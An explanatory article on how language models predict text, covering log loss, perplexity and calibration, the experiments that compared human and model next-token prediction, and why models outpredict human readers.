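# How language models outpredict human readers and infer hidden traits of authors

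## How a language model predicts text and how predictions are scored

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Large ones are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on text that people wrote, much of it from the web. The network predicts how a document continues, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers to make that text slightly more probable next time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this stage pretraining in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, and credit it with most of what the models learn about language and the world. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on models of this kind.

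Small language models from several years ago predict the next piece of ordinary web text better than people do. Larger models can infer things about an author that the text never states, such as age, sex, state of mind and sometimes a name. Both abilities bear on the open question of whether a model that learns from human writing is limited to what people have put into words, or can also learn patterns in the writing that no one, including the writers, has described.

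### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a technical reference on the network design behind most current language models, notes that a word-level vocabulary has to be very large and still fails on any new word, while single characters make the sequences very long. Language models generally compromise by using a vocabulary of common segments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre", which the tokenizer can combine to form words that have no entry of their own.

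GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Småprat* (2021), a paper on adapting a relative of GPT-2 to Swedish conversation, explains where this number comes from. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so it can represent any text. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding then adds 50,000 tokens, each made by merging units that often occur side by side. One last token marks the end of a text. Frequent English words are single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, while a rare surname may take four or five. The merged tokens depend heavily on the text used to build the vocabulary, and one built from Swedish conversations shared only about 8,000 of them with GPT-2. Vocabularies have since grown, some to 200,000 tokens or more, but the relevant figure for the experiments with human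 guessers is about 50,000.

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The prediction is this whole list, not just the most likely token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an imagined model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model would also give a tiny probability to each of the other fifty thousand tokens, however implausible.

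### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of positions at which the predictor's single best guess is the token that came next. People can be scored this way too, since anyone can name one word. But Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that this score discards almost everything in the prediction. If two models' best guess is "all", they get the same score whether or not "all" comes next, even if one gave it a probability of 0.44 and the other 0.99.

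Log loss uses the probabilities themselves. Take the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, change the sign, and average over all positions:

L = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2) + … + log₂ p(token N)]

Each p here is the probability the model gives the true token, given all the text before it. The score is in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and a lower score is better. Papers also call this score cross-entropy or negative log likelihood.

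Suppose a model predicts a three-token text one token at a time and gives the actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Halving a token's probability adds one bit to its loss, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits per token.

Perplexity puts the same result on a different scale by raising two to the power of the log loss, which here gives 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Perplexity does not determine how often the model's best guess was right. The token with probability 1/2 was the best guess (barring a tie), but whether the tokens at 1/4 and 1/8 were also best guesses depends on how the model spread the remaining probability, which does not affect the log loss. Top-1 accuracy on this text could therefore be one third, two thirds or 100%, all with a perplexity of 4.

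Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes worsen it sharply. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this heavy penalty for giving a low probability to what then happened as a defining trait of the score. If the example had a fourth token, to which the model had given a probability of one in a million, that token alone would add about 20 bits and raise the perplexity of the whole text from 4 to about 89.

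Log loss registers improvements that don't change a model's best guess. Suppose that after the words "The morning was" a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.20 and "damp" 0.01, and that further training raises "damp" to 0.02. "Cold" is still the best guess, so top-1 accuracy stays the same. But wherever "damp" is the true next word, the loss is now one bit lower. Raising the true token's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 would lower it by the same amount, because only the ratio of the new probability to the old one matters. Even a one percent increase in that probability at every position, for instance from 0.0200 to 0.0202, lowers the loss by 0.014 bits per token. Nobody reading a sentence would notice the difference, but over a billion tokens it adds up to about 14 million bits. Since training adjusts the network to lower this loss, a regularity too faint to change any best guess can still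 affect what the network learns.

A model cannot raise every probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of "damp" lowers the probabilities of other words, so it improves the model's average score only if "damp" follows such openings more often than the old probability implied. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the logarithmic score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. If a word follows in 70 percent of cases, a forecast of 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50 percent and 1.10 bits for a forecast of 90 percent.

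A model's loss per token depends on how the text is divided into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V entries. Its loss is log₂ V bits at every position, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary but only 8 for a vocabulary of 256 bytes. The second model has the lower loss per token only because its smaller vocabulary divides the text into more, smaller tokens. Researchers usually respond by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this does not fully remove the effect of vocabulary size, since untrained models get their best score per byte on English web text with a vocabulary of around 24,000 entries. The clean way to compare two predictors, human or machine, is to give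 them the same text in the same tokens.

### Calibration

A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual example of a classifier that should be right in 80 percent of the cases where it is 80 percent confident. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every token its overall frequency in English would be well calibrated but nearly useless. To achieve a low log loss, a predictor must be calibrated and also adjust its probabilities to the context.

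Models that have only had pretraining tend to be well calibrated about the next token, although nobody trains them for it separately. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the loss. If a model were 70 percent confident on a certain class of questions but right on only 60 percent of them, lowering the probability of its favored answer whenever its confidence was 70 percent would reduce the log loss. Training works by reducing log loss, so it should already have made a correction that easy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is well calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining makes all the easy corrections, and can prove only weaker versions of that claim. Their experiments are consistent with it. Across models from four families, with between half a billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers, the pretrained versions were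 reliably calibrated when they answered questions directly, in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

### Predicting text and writing it

A model that predicts text can also write it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model draws the next token at random according to its probabilities, perhaps "all", and adds it to the text. It then computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all" and repeats the process. Chatbots produce their replies this way. Prediction and writing are still different skills, even though the same model does both.

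A writer needs only one good continuation, but a predictor has to estimate how likely each possible one is. Someone can finish "thanks for" with "all the fish" without considering how often other people would have written "your help", "the lift" or a misspelling. A predictor has to consider all of these, and errors in its probabilities add bits to its average loss. Shlegeris and colleagues use this difference to explain how language models can predict text better than people do, even though people wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. They argue that to predict well, a network has to devote capacity to any feature that carries information about the next token, including features that don't affect whether a text seems coherent. One such feature is whether a website puts a comma before "and" in a list. Readers wouldn't think worse of a writer for either habit, but a predictor that has learned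 the site's habit will score better on its lists.

Predicting text is hardest, compared with writing it, when the writer has information that isn't yet on the page. Typing your own phone number takes no skill, but someone who has never seen the number has at best about a one in ten chance of predicting most of the digits, a loss of 3.3 bits for each. So even a perfect predictor would have some log loss on ordinary text, and a high loss on a passage may be due more to the passage than to the predictor.

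### Base models and assistants

A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. To make an assistant that reliably replies, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning), and often on human judgments of which of its answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The assistant still outputs a probability for every token, but these probabilities are no longer estimates of what a person would have written next.

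*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured how this extra training affects prediction. The study compared two families of base models, Meta's Llama 2 and OLMo, with assistants built from them, on nine collections of text that ranged from scientific papers and news to conversations with chatbots. The assistants had consistently higher perplexity, even on the conversations, which their extra training should have helped them predict. After further training on the target text, the assistants still predicted it less well than base models given the same training. The assistants also concentrated probability on a few tokens. When an assistant continued its own writing, its top token had an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models.

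Those models are old now, but newer ones show a related loss in calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, both as base models and as assistants. They measured the calibration gap by grouping answers by stated probability and averaging the difference between that probability and the share of correct answers. By the figures in their table, average accuracy was 68 percent for the base models and 73 percent for the assistants, but the average calibration gap rose from 6 percentage points to 22. It reached 42 points for the smaller Gemma assistant. The extra training caused most of the increase, and the chat format caused a smaller part. The assistants were also more confident in an answer presented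 as their own than in the identical answer from a user.

Part of the reason may be how models are evaluated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that developers mostly do not measure calibration, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a blind guess always has a better expected score.

The choice between base model and assistant therefore affects what a test can show. Shlegeris and colleagues compared human guessers with base models, on the task those models were trained for. People who paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it are using an assistant. If its reply gives a confidence of 90 percent, that figure needs checking against how often such replies are right.

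## Experiments that pit people against models at guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues gave people and language models the same prediction task on the same ordinary web text, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and Roger later described it as a three-week project. The results first appeared in 2022 in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and then in a paper. They published a revised paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, adding analyses that reviewers had suggested, some of which weakened the original claims.

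The study consisted of two online games. In one, players guessed the most likely next token, which gives top-1 accuracy. In the other, they gave probabilities, which were used to estimate human perplexity.

### Guessing the most likely token

Sixty people played the first game for $30 an hour. They were staff and advisers of the lab, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Each player worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training text. The player typed the token that seemed most likely to come next, then saw the correct one before guessing again, so players always had the correct preceding text, as a model does. They made 18,530 guesses. The site offered no way to enter a line break or certain broken characters, so Shlegeris and colleagues left out the 6.3 percent of questions where one of these was the answer.

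Players were right 29 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), scored 56 percent on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with about a thousandth as many parameters, scored higher than every player. People had done slightly better against the models in the forum post's figures, where GPT-3 scored 49 percent and one player beat a different model with 125 million parameters. That player had made only 70 guesses, so luck could have moved the score by five or ten percentage points.

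Guessing the exact next token is harder than it sounds. One reader who tried it reported guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Those guesses show a good grasp of the passage, but top-1 accuracy counts them as misses, for models as well as people.

Practice did not seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours, and their accuracies ranged from 26 to 32 percent. With 500 guesses, chance alone can move a score by about two points either way, so most of that spread could be luck. Each score averages all of a player's guesses, so it would partly hide any improvement toward the end. But the scores are too low for any of these players to have quickly come close to GPT-3's accuracy.

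The models might also have had an unfair advantage if their training data included the test pages. GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a huge text collection that may include some of the same web pages. Shlegeris and colleagues checked whether these models do better on the parts of the Pile used for training than on the parts held back. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1 percent on the training text and 48.3 percent on the held-back text, and the differences for the larger models were equally small, so memorization can't explain a lead of twenty points or more.

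The most serious objection to this first game is that people don't read in GPT-2's tokens, so a player who correctly foresees a long name still has to work out where the tokenizer cuts it. The site blocked entries that weren't tokens, but players still couldn't know the whole vocabulary. For the revised paper, Roger repeated the comparison on whole words only. He kept a token if it consisted of a space followed only by letters and the next token also began with a space. This left 62 percent of the data, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

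In a comment under the forum post, Roger took this as a sign that tokenization was a big reason for people's poor scores. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, because the filter also removes many rare proper names, and a model may know far better than a person how common those names are. Players may also have tended to guess whole words, which would help them on the tokens that the filter keeps.

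Other experiments avoided the problem by asking for words. In a neuroscience study by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022), fifty people predicted the next word in a podcast transcript. Their top-1 accuracy was 28 percent, and GPT-2's was 36 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues, who cite this study as the closest precedent for their own, caution that one podcast does not represent web text in general. The 8-point gap is much smaller than the 27-point gap between their players and GPT-3, but GPT-2 is also a much weaker model. In an experiment by Owens and colleagues (1997), eight people filled in missing words and were right 26 percent of the time, even though they could see the words after the gap. A person's best guess at a word seems to be right a little more than a quarter of the time, regardless of the details of the task.

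### How to get a perplexity out of a person

Language models are trained to lower their log loss, so a fair test of people on the same task must measure the probability they give to the true token. A person can't practically write down a probability for each of fifty thousand tokens, and asking "how likely is 'dedication' here?" would give the answer away. Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked about pairs of tokens, following a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

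In this second game, the player reads the opening of a web page, at most 120 tokens long, and then sees two candidates for the next token. One is the true token, and the other is a continuation generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player states how likely the first candidate is to be the true one by choosing among eleven values (1, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 and 99 percent). A screenshot in the paper shows a news story from Maggie Valley that breaks off after "The marketing director for the", with the candidates "Prairie" and "Hay". Tokens can be pieces of words, so "Hay" could be the start of "Haywood", the North Carolina county where Maggie Valley lies.

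Some notation is needed to turn such answers into a perplexity. Let y be the true token and x a rival. Let h(x) be the probability that the person gives to x in this context, and g(x) the probability that GPT-2 small gives to it. Each answer supplies the person's odds of rival to true token:

r(x) = h(x) / h(y)

A player who is 80 percent sure of the true token has given the rival odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

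These odds are enough to recover h(y). The person's probabilities for the whole vocabulary add up to 1, so if we divide them all by h(y), the results add up to 1/h(y):

1/h(y) = sum of r(x) over every token x in the vocabulary

Used directly, this formula would take about 50,000 questions for a single position. But nearly all of those tokens would be absurd in the context and add almost nothing to the sum. Importance sampling is a way to estimate such a sum from a few well-chosen terms. It picks tokens at random, favoring those likely to matter, and divides each term by the probability of picking it, which cancels the favoritism. Here GPT-2 small does the picking, so rival x comes up with probability g(x):

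1/h(y) = average of r(x) / g(x), over rivals x that GPT-2 small produces

The terms in this average can still vary wildly, because g(x) may be tiny. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore multiply both sides by g(y):

g(y)/h(y) = average of [g(y)/g(x)] × r(x)

If the person and GPT-2 small assign the same probabilities, then r(x) equals g(x)/g(y) and every term is 1, however unlikely the rival token is. The closer their probabilities are, the fewer questions it takes to get a good estimate. The base-2 logarithm of g(y)/h(y) is the number of bits by which the person's loss on this token exceeds GPT-2 small's. Averaging this difference over many positions and adding GPT-2 small's loss, which is easy to compute, gives the human log loss and therefore the human perplexity.

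For example, GPT-2 small might give the true token a probability of 0.2 and two rival tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. If the player is 80 percent sure of the true token over the first rival, the odds of that rival relative to the true token are 0.25. If the player can't decide between the true token and the second rival, the odds are 1.

First rival: (0.2 / 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.5

Second rival: (0.2 / 0.4) × 1 = 0.5

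The average is 0.5, so the person's implied probability for the true token is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The person's loss on this token is 1.32 bits, exactly one bit lower than GPT-2 small's loss of 2.32 bits.

### Paying players to ignore what they know

The method as described so far has a loophole, because the players know that one of the two candidates came from a language model. In the example, the player thinks the true token y and the second rival x are equally likely to come next, at 0.4 each. Suppose the player also knows that GPT-2 small gives x a probability of 0.4 and y only 0.2. The probability that the text continues with y and the model produced x is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the probability that the text continues with x and the model produced y is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The first is twice as likely, so a player who reasons this way would answer 67 percent instead of 50. A player who thought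 GPT-2 small wrote exactly like the web would answer 50 percent every time, and the answers would contain no information about h.

Shlegeris and colleagues correct for this in the scoring. A player who gives the correct candidate a probability p earns log(p), the ordinary logarithmic score, multiplied by the probability that GPT-2 small gave to that candidate. In the example, y is correct two thirds of the time with a weight of 0.2, and x is correct one third of the time with a weight of 0.4. Both products are 0.133, so the two outcomes count equally and the best answer is 50 percent, which is what the player actually expects of the text.

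The same cancellation works in general. If p is the player's answer for y, the expected reward is proportional to

h(y) g(x) × g(y) log(p) + h(x) g(y) × g(x) log(1 − p)

Both terms contain the factor g(x)g(y), so it doesn't affect which p is best. The remaining expression, h(y) log(p) + h(x) log(1 − p), is largest when p = h(y) / (h(y) + h(x)). This holds even if the player is wrong about g, as long as the player uses the same belief about g to guess where the rival came from and to guess the weights.

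Optimal play demands a lot from someone playing a game on a website. Shlegeris and colleagues rescaled the score so that answering 50 percent always earned zero, and told players to imagine that the rival was a random token from the rest of the vocabulary. They call the assumption of optimal play questionable, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. One person who tried the game lost 400 points on a single answer of 30 percent and reported a bug. GPT-2 small had probably assigned the right token a high probability, which gave that round a large weight. Players also received a flat $15 for 120 rounds, about half an hour's work, so their only incentive to follow the optimal strategy was the points.

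### The result and its error bars

Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis uses 1,640 comparisons. That total exactly matches 19 players finishing a set of 40 questions and 11 finishing a set of 80, so the estimate uses data from at most 30 people. The models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium with 345 million parameters, and a two-layer network with 14 million parameters that the researchers trained themselves. To make the comparison fair, they also ran GPT-2 medium and the two-layer network through the estimator.

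People had a higher perplexity than the models. Shlegeris and colleagues chart the human value without giving a number, but in the forum post they describe it as inconsistent with an older range whose upper end is about 60 per token, which puts it above 60. GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of about 29 on the held-out part of the Pile, and GPT-Neo-1.3B about 18. On those figures, people do worse than even the smaller model by at least one bit per token.

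The data cover only 120 positions, and the loss varies a great deal from token to token, so the error bars are wide. The estimate is also biased in favor of the human players. Occasionally GPT-2 small produces a rival token to which it assigns a very low probability but which the person finds plausible, and this adds an enormous term to the estimated loss. With only about ten rivals per position, most samples miss such cases, so the estimate comes out too low. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this effect on models whose true loss they knew. With around 40 rivals per position, the estimate was up to half a bit too low for a model very unlike GPT-2 small, and the shortfall with ten rivals is presumably larger. People differ from GPT-2 small more than most models do, so this bias makes their loss look lower on the chart than it is.

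Poor calibration has the opposite effect, and the researchers accept that it probably explains part of the result. In the earlier example, suppose the player wrongly prefers the first rival to the true token. If the player puts 90 percent on the rival, the odds are 9 and the loss on this token is 5.5 bits. At 99 percent, the odds are 99 and the loss is 9 bits. Choosing the last option on the scale instead of the one before it adds 3.4 bits to the loss, even though most people would struggle to say which of the two they meant. A reader who scored well at the game reported losing the most by failing to distinguish 99 percent from 90.

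The eleven fixed options also limit what even a perfect player can express. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and a rival 0.0005, and the player agrees. The term for that rival should be 1, but the most extreme answer available is 99 percent, which makes the odds 1/99 instead of 1/1000 and raises the term to about 10. To account for this limit, Shlegeris and colleagues also scored the models with every answer rounded to the nearest option, and then tried coarser scales of five and three options. The models' perplexity rose significantly, while the human perplexity hardly changed. This fits Roger's suggestion that people's answers contained little fine-grained information to begin with, and that much of the models' lead in this game comes from distinguishing a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent one.

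The estimator also treats all players as one person with a single set of probabilities, an assumption that its inventors call dubious in the forum post. Suppose one player gives the true token a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.01. Their losses are 1.3 and 6.6 bits, or 4.0 on average. Pooling their odds amounts to averaging 1/h, which is 2.5 for the first player and 100 for the second. The average is about 51, which gives a pooled loss of 5.7 bits. So wherever players disagree, plain pooling makes the group look worse than its average member. Shlegeris and colleagues recomputed everything a hundred times with a random half of the players left out, and the human perplexity stayed above the models'. This shows that a few very weak players weren't responsible for the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of pooling.

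The estimate of human perplexity has errors in both directions, so the exact value is unknown. The ranking of models above people is more reliable, at least for the larger models. The weakest claim was about the two-layer network. In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that people are worse than this tiny model at judging one token against another, but the revised paper makes that claim only about GPT-2 small. Restricting the second game to the 84 positions where the true token was a whole word did not change the conclusions.

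### Older estimates of human prediction

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess text one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses they needed to get each letter right. If someone needs one guess for half the letters, two for a quarter, three for an eighth and four for an eighth, the entropy of their guess counts is 1.75 bits. This entropy is the average loss of a predictor that uses those frequencies as its probabilities. From such records, Shannon estimated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter.

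OpenWebText tokens average 4.5 characters, so multiplying Shannon's range by 4.5 and raising two to the result gives a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. The forum post reports that its own result is inconsistent with this range and offers several explanations. Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been better at the game or had more practice. Their text was a biography of Thomas Jefferson, not a mixture of web pages. The web game may also overstate human perplexity because of poor calibration and rounding.

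Matthew Barnett, a commenter, objected that Shannon wanted the entropy of English for an ideal predictor and used people only to estimate it. Shlegeris and his co-authors answered that people stood in for the ideal predictor, so the result still describes people. Both points are fair, but they apply to different ends of the range. The lower figure of 0.6 bits is a bound on what any predictor could achieve, and no person performed at that level. The upper figure of 1.3 bits is what a person's guesses would score after someone else attached the right probabilities to them. Shannon's subjects only had to rank the letters, so they lost nothing by misjudging their confidence. If even that generous method gives people a perplexity near 60, it is not surprising that a game that penalizes every misjudged probability gives a somewhat higher value.

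In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their capital among the possible next symbols in proportion to how likely they thought each one was, so the growth of the capital reveals the probabilities. If the game uses 26 letters and a space and pays 27 times the stake on the right symbol, a player who always has half the capital on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 each time. That growth implies a loss of one bit per symbol. In reply to Barnett, Shlegeris and his co-authors acknowledged that Cover and King's estimate is higher than Shannon's and consistent with their own. They added that the betting method has the same weakness as theirs, since a badly calibrated gambler loses money even if he reads well.

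An earlier estimate suggested that people were comfortably ahead of GPT-3. In a 2020 presentation on the model, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. The two numbers come from different collections of text, but Shlegeris and colleagues consider the origin of the 12 a much bigger problem. It comes from Shen and colleagues (2017), who had people rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predict words. For several language models, they plotted the ratio of top ratings to bottom ones against the model's perplexity and fitted a curve. They then extended the curve far beyond their best model, a small network of an older type, to the ratio that human sentences achieve, and took the perplexity at that point as the human figure.

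This estimate relies on a long extrapolation, and it is based on how human a piece of writing looks. If the curve held, it would give the perplexity a model of that older type might need to write like a person. It doesn't measure how well people predict text, since people can write human sentences and still be poor at predicting other people's.

OpenAI had also suggested, without citing a source, that humans would have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, compared with 3.0 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the human figure was an educated guess based on how the test was built. The passages were also chosen so that readers can work out the last word from the broad context, so scores on them are a poor guide to how well people predict ordinary text.

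### Whether the contest is fair

Commenters on the forum post argued at length about what the games had measured, starting with the role of practice. When people call a Go program superhuman, they are comparing it with players who have trained for years and been selected through tournaments from a large population, whereas the paid volunteers had spent five hours guessing tokens. Shlegeris and his co-authors conceded part of this. They wrote in the revised paper that some people might beat GPT-2 small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that a win over much larger models was very unlikely.

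Anecdotal evidence supports the concession. One reader reported scoring 747 points on the 40-question version of the pair game, compared with −55 for the two-layer network, 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for GPT-2 medium. Another reader scored 175, while the two-layer network scored 921. People who post their scores aren't a random sample, and single runs are noisy, as the two-layer network's scores of −55 and 921 show. But a careful player can apparently get close to GPT-2 small in some runs.

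One commenter went further and denied that the games test human prediction at all. On this view, much of the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, so the language areas may well compute something like next-word probabilities during reading. The player cannot access those computations and must instead read, reason consciously and click a mouse, in a task they have hardly practiced. The commenter said the comparable test for GPT-3 would be to play the same web game through a robot with a camera, and that it would fail completely. The commenter thought human brains probably predict text at least as well as the models of the time did.

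Others replied that the same complaint would disqualify every contest between people and machines. The Go program didn't have to look at the board or pick up the stones either, and people still consider calculators better at arithmetic even though someone has to type in the numbers. If the brain contains an excellent text predictor whose output never reaches a person's answers, people are still bad at predicting text in any way that someone could use or check. In the end, both sides agreed about what would happen in an actual game but disagreed about whether the game mattered.

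The sceptical commenter also argued that people must be better than GPT-3 at prediction, because they were better at writing and mathematics, and language models acquire such skills by learning to predict text. The weak step is the assumption that people acquired their skills in the same way. Another commenter pointed out that predicting what a stranger means or what mood they are in matters a lot in life, while predicting which of several equivalent wordings they will choose hardly matters. People could be much better than GPT-3 at predicting meaning and mood, and much worse at predicting wording. Perplexity depends heavily on wording, so there may be no part of the brain that could beat GPT-3 on it.

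Barnett objected to the name of the task. He argued that we build language models to write, so the natural test is whether a judge can tell a long passage by the model from one by a person. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by imitating human players, they would call it human-level once it played as well as a person, not once it could forecast a player's next muscle movement. Shlegeris and his co-authors replied that they had set out to compare people and models on the task that models are trained on, which is a different skill from writing. The result interested them because of interpretability, since a model that predicts better than the people examining it probably uses patterns they don't know. Another participant noted that the probability of a long text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that is ahead on each token is also ahead on whole articles. If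 the standard is "whatever people would write", people meet it perfectly by definition and no machine could surpass them.

After the reviews, Roger wrote that the original results had been slightly overstated and that he no longer considered the comparison with GPT-2 small clear-cut. He remained confident that people are much worse at predicting the next token than the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B, which has 1.6 billion parameters. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the one in the 2022 post.

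Evidence about newer models comes from research on reading, which doesn't require a guessing game. Readers' expectations about upcoming words affect how they read, so a model's probabilities should help explain reading behavior if they resemble those expectations. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that in the last few years models have become better at predicting the next word but less useful for explaining how people read. They argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can. The argument is indirect and doesn't yield a human perplexity. But it avoids most of the objections to the web games, because people who are just reading don't have to learn a tokenizer, state a probability or click on anything.

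## Where the models' advantage in prediction comes from

A language model can beat people at guessing the next token simply by remembering more. Its training text may have included the fact that a sentence is about to state, or it may still have access to a name that the reader forgot forty pages ago. Neither would show that the model had learned anything people can't put into words. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute current models' lead over human readers to these two advantages, stronger long-term and short-term memory. Shlegeris and colleagues pointed to a less obvious source, the small regularities that make no difference to whether a text seems coherent.

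### Knowledge of facts and phrases

Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Many readers never learned that the answer is Tupelo, or have forgotten it. A reader who considers 32 cities equally likely, including Tupelo, has a loss of 5 bits on that word. A model that gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits.

Another example, from real data, is a passage whose next word was "Carrington", the surname of an astronomer. Meta's model Llama 3 gave high probabilities to several astronomers' names, including the right one. Most of the 41 people who tried to continue the same passage did not guess it.

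Language models are exposed to far more words than people are. A typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training text contained as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The ratio would still be 15,000 for an adult who had taken in ten times as many words as the child. The training text also includes a lot of factual material, such as Wikipedia articles, and models forget less of what they process than people do. They can sometimes memorize a passage after a handful of exposures. Oh and Linzen expect models to have the same advantage with set phrases such as "spill the beans", since a model can store them from far more dialects and registers than any one person uses.

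If knowledge matters this much, models' advantage over people should come mainly from words that carry information. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found this pattern by comparing 17 models with records of how long people spent reading each word. The larger models departed most from readers on names, other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the average loss of the largest models was typically more than 2 bits lower than that of the smallest, compared with a difference of less than 1 bit on modal verbs such as "could".

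Slow reading at a name doesn't prove that the reader failed to predict it. People take longer to read "Elvis Presley" than "a singer" partly because the name brings more associations to mind. A language model easily predicts "Presley" after "Elvis".

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises general knowledge as a possible confound in the comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues. Knowing more is a legitimate advantage if the claim is only that models predict web text better than people. But to show that models have found patterns people can't see, researchers first have to set aside the models' extra factual knowledge, because anyone can state a fact such as the astronomer's name being Carrington.

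### Memory of the text at hand

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) used repeated texts to separate memory from knowledge. They took five passages of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and joined two to four copies of each end to end. A hundred people watched the words appear one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the presentation paused and participants saw the last ten words and had to predict the next one. They knew that there would be repetition but not where. The researchers ran the same texts through GPT-2 small, which they had adapted to predict whole words.

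Vaidya and colleagues analyzed one passage word by word. On the first pass, people and the model tended to predict the same words well, and the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87. It fell to 0.24 on the second pass and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each repetition, while the model was nearly perfect after seeing the passage once. In a larger test of the model alone, using random passages of up to 570 words, its perplexity also dropped to a near-perfect level after a few repetitions.

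The researchers then looked for the mechanism. GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its layers contain attention heads, which give each earlier word a weight and pass on information from the words with the most weight. Some of them, which earlier researchers had named induction heads, give weight to the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. For example, one passage contains "we're at this farmhouse". When the model reaches "this" for the second time, an induction head puts its weight on "farmhouse", which helps the model predict that word. In GPT-2 small, this copying pattern appears sharply in the sixth of twelve layers and continues to the last.

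Vaidya and colleagues biased the model's attention toward recent words to make its memory more human, setting the strength of the bias to match people's answers. With the bias in layer 6, the model's accuracy on repeated passages moved toward the human level. But its perplexity on other stories without repeated passages rose by more than 40 percent, or about half a bit per word. They conclude that at least part of the model's general predictive skill comes from recall that people don't have.

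Half a bit is at best a rough estimate of how much copying helps prediction. The bias also reduced attention to earlier words that had nothing to do with copying, and the model was not retrained to compensate. Biasing the layers below the sixth also made the model's predictions somewhat more humanlike on repeated text, even though the copying pattern is largely absent from those layers.

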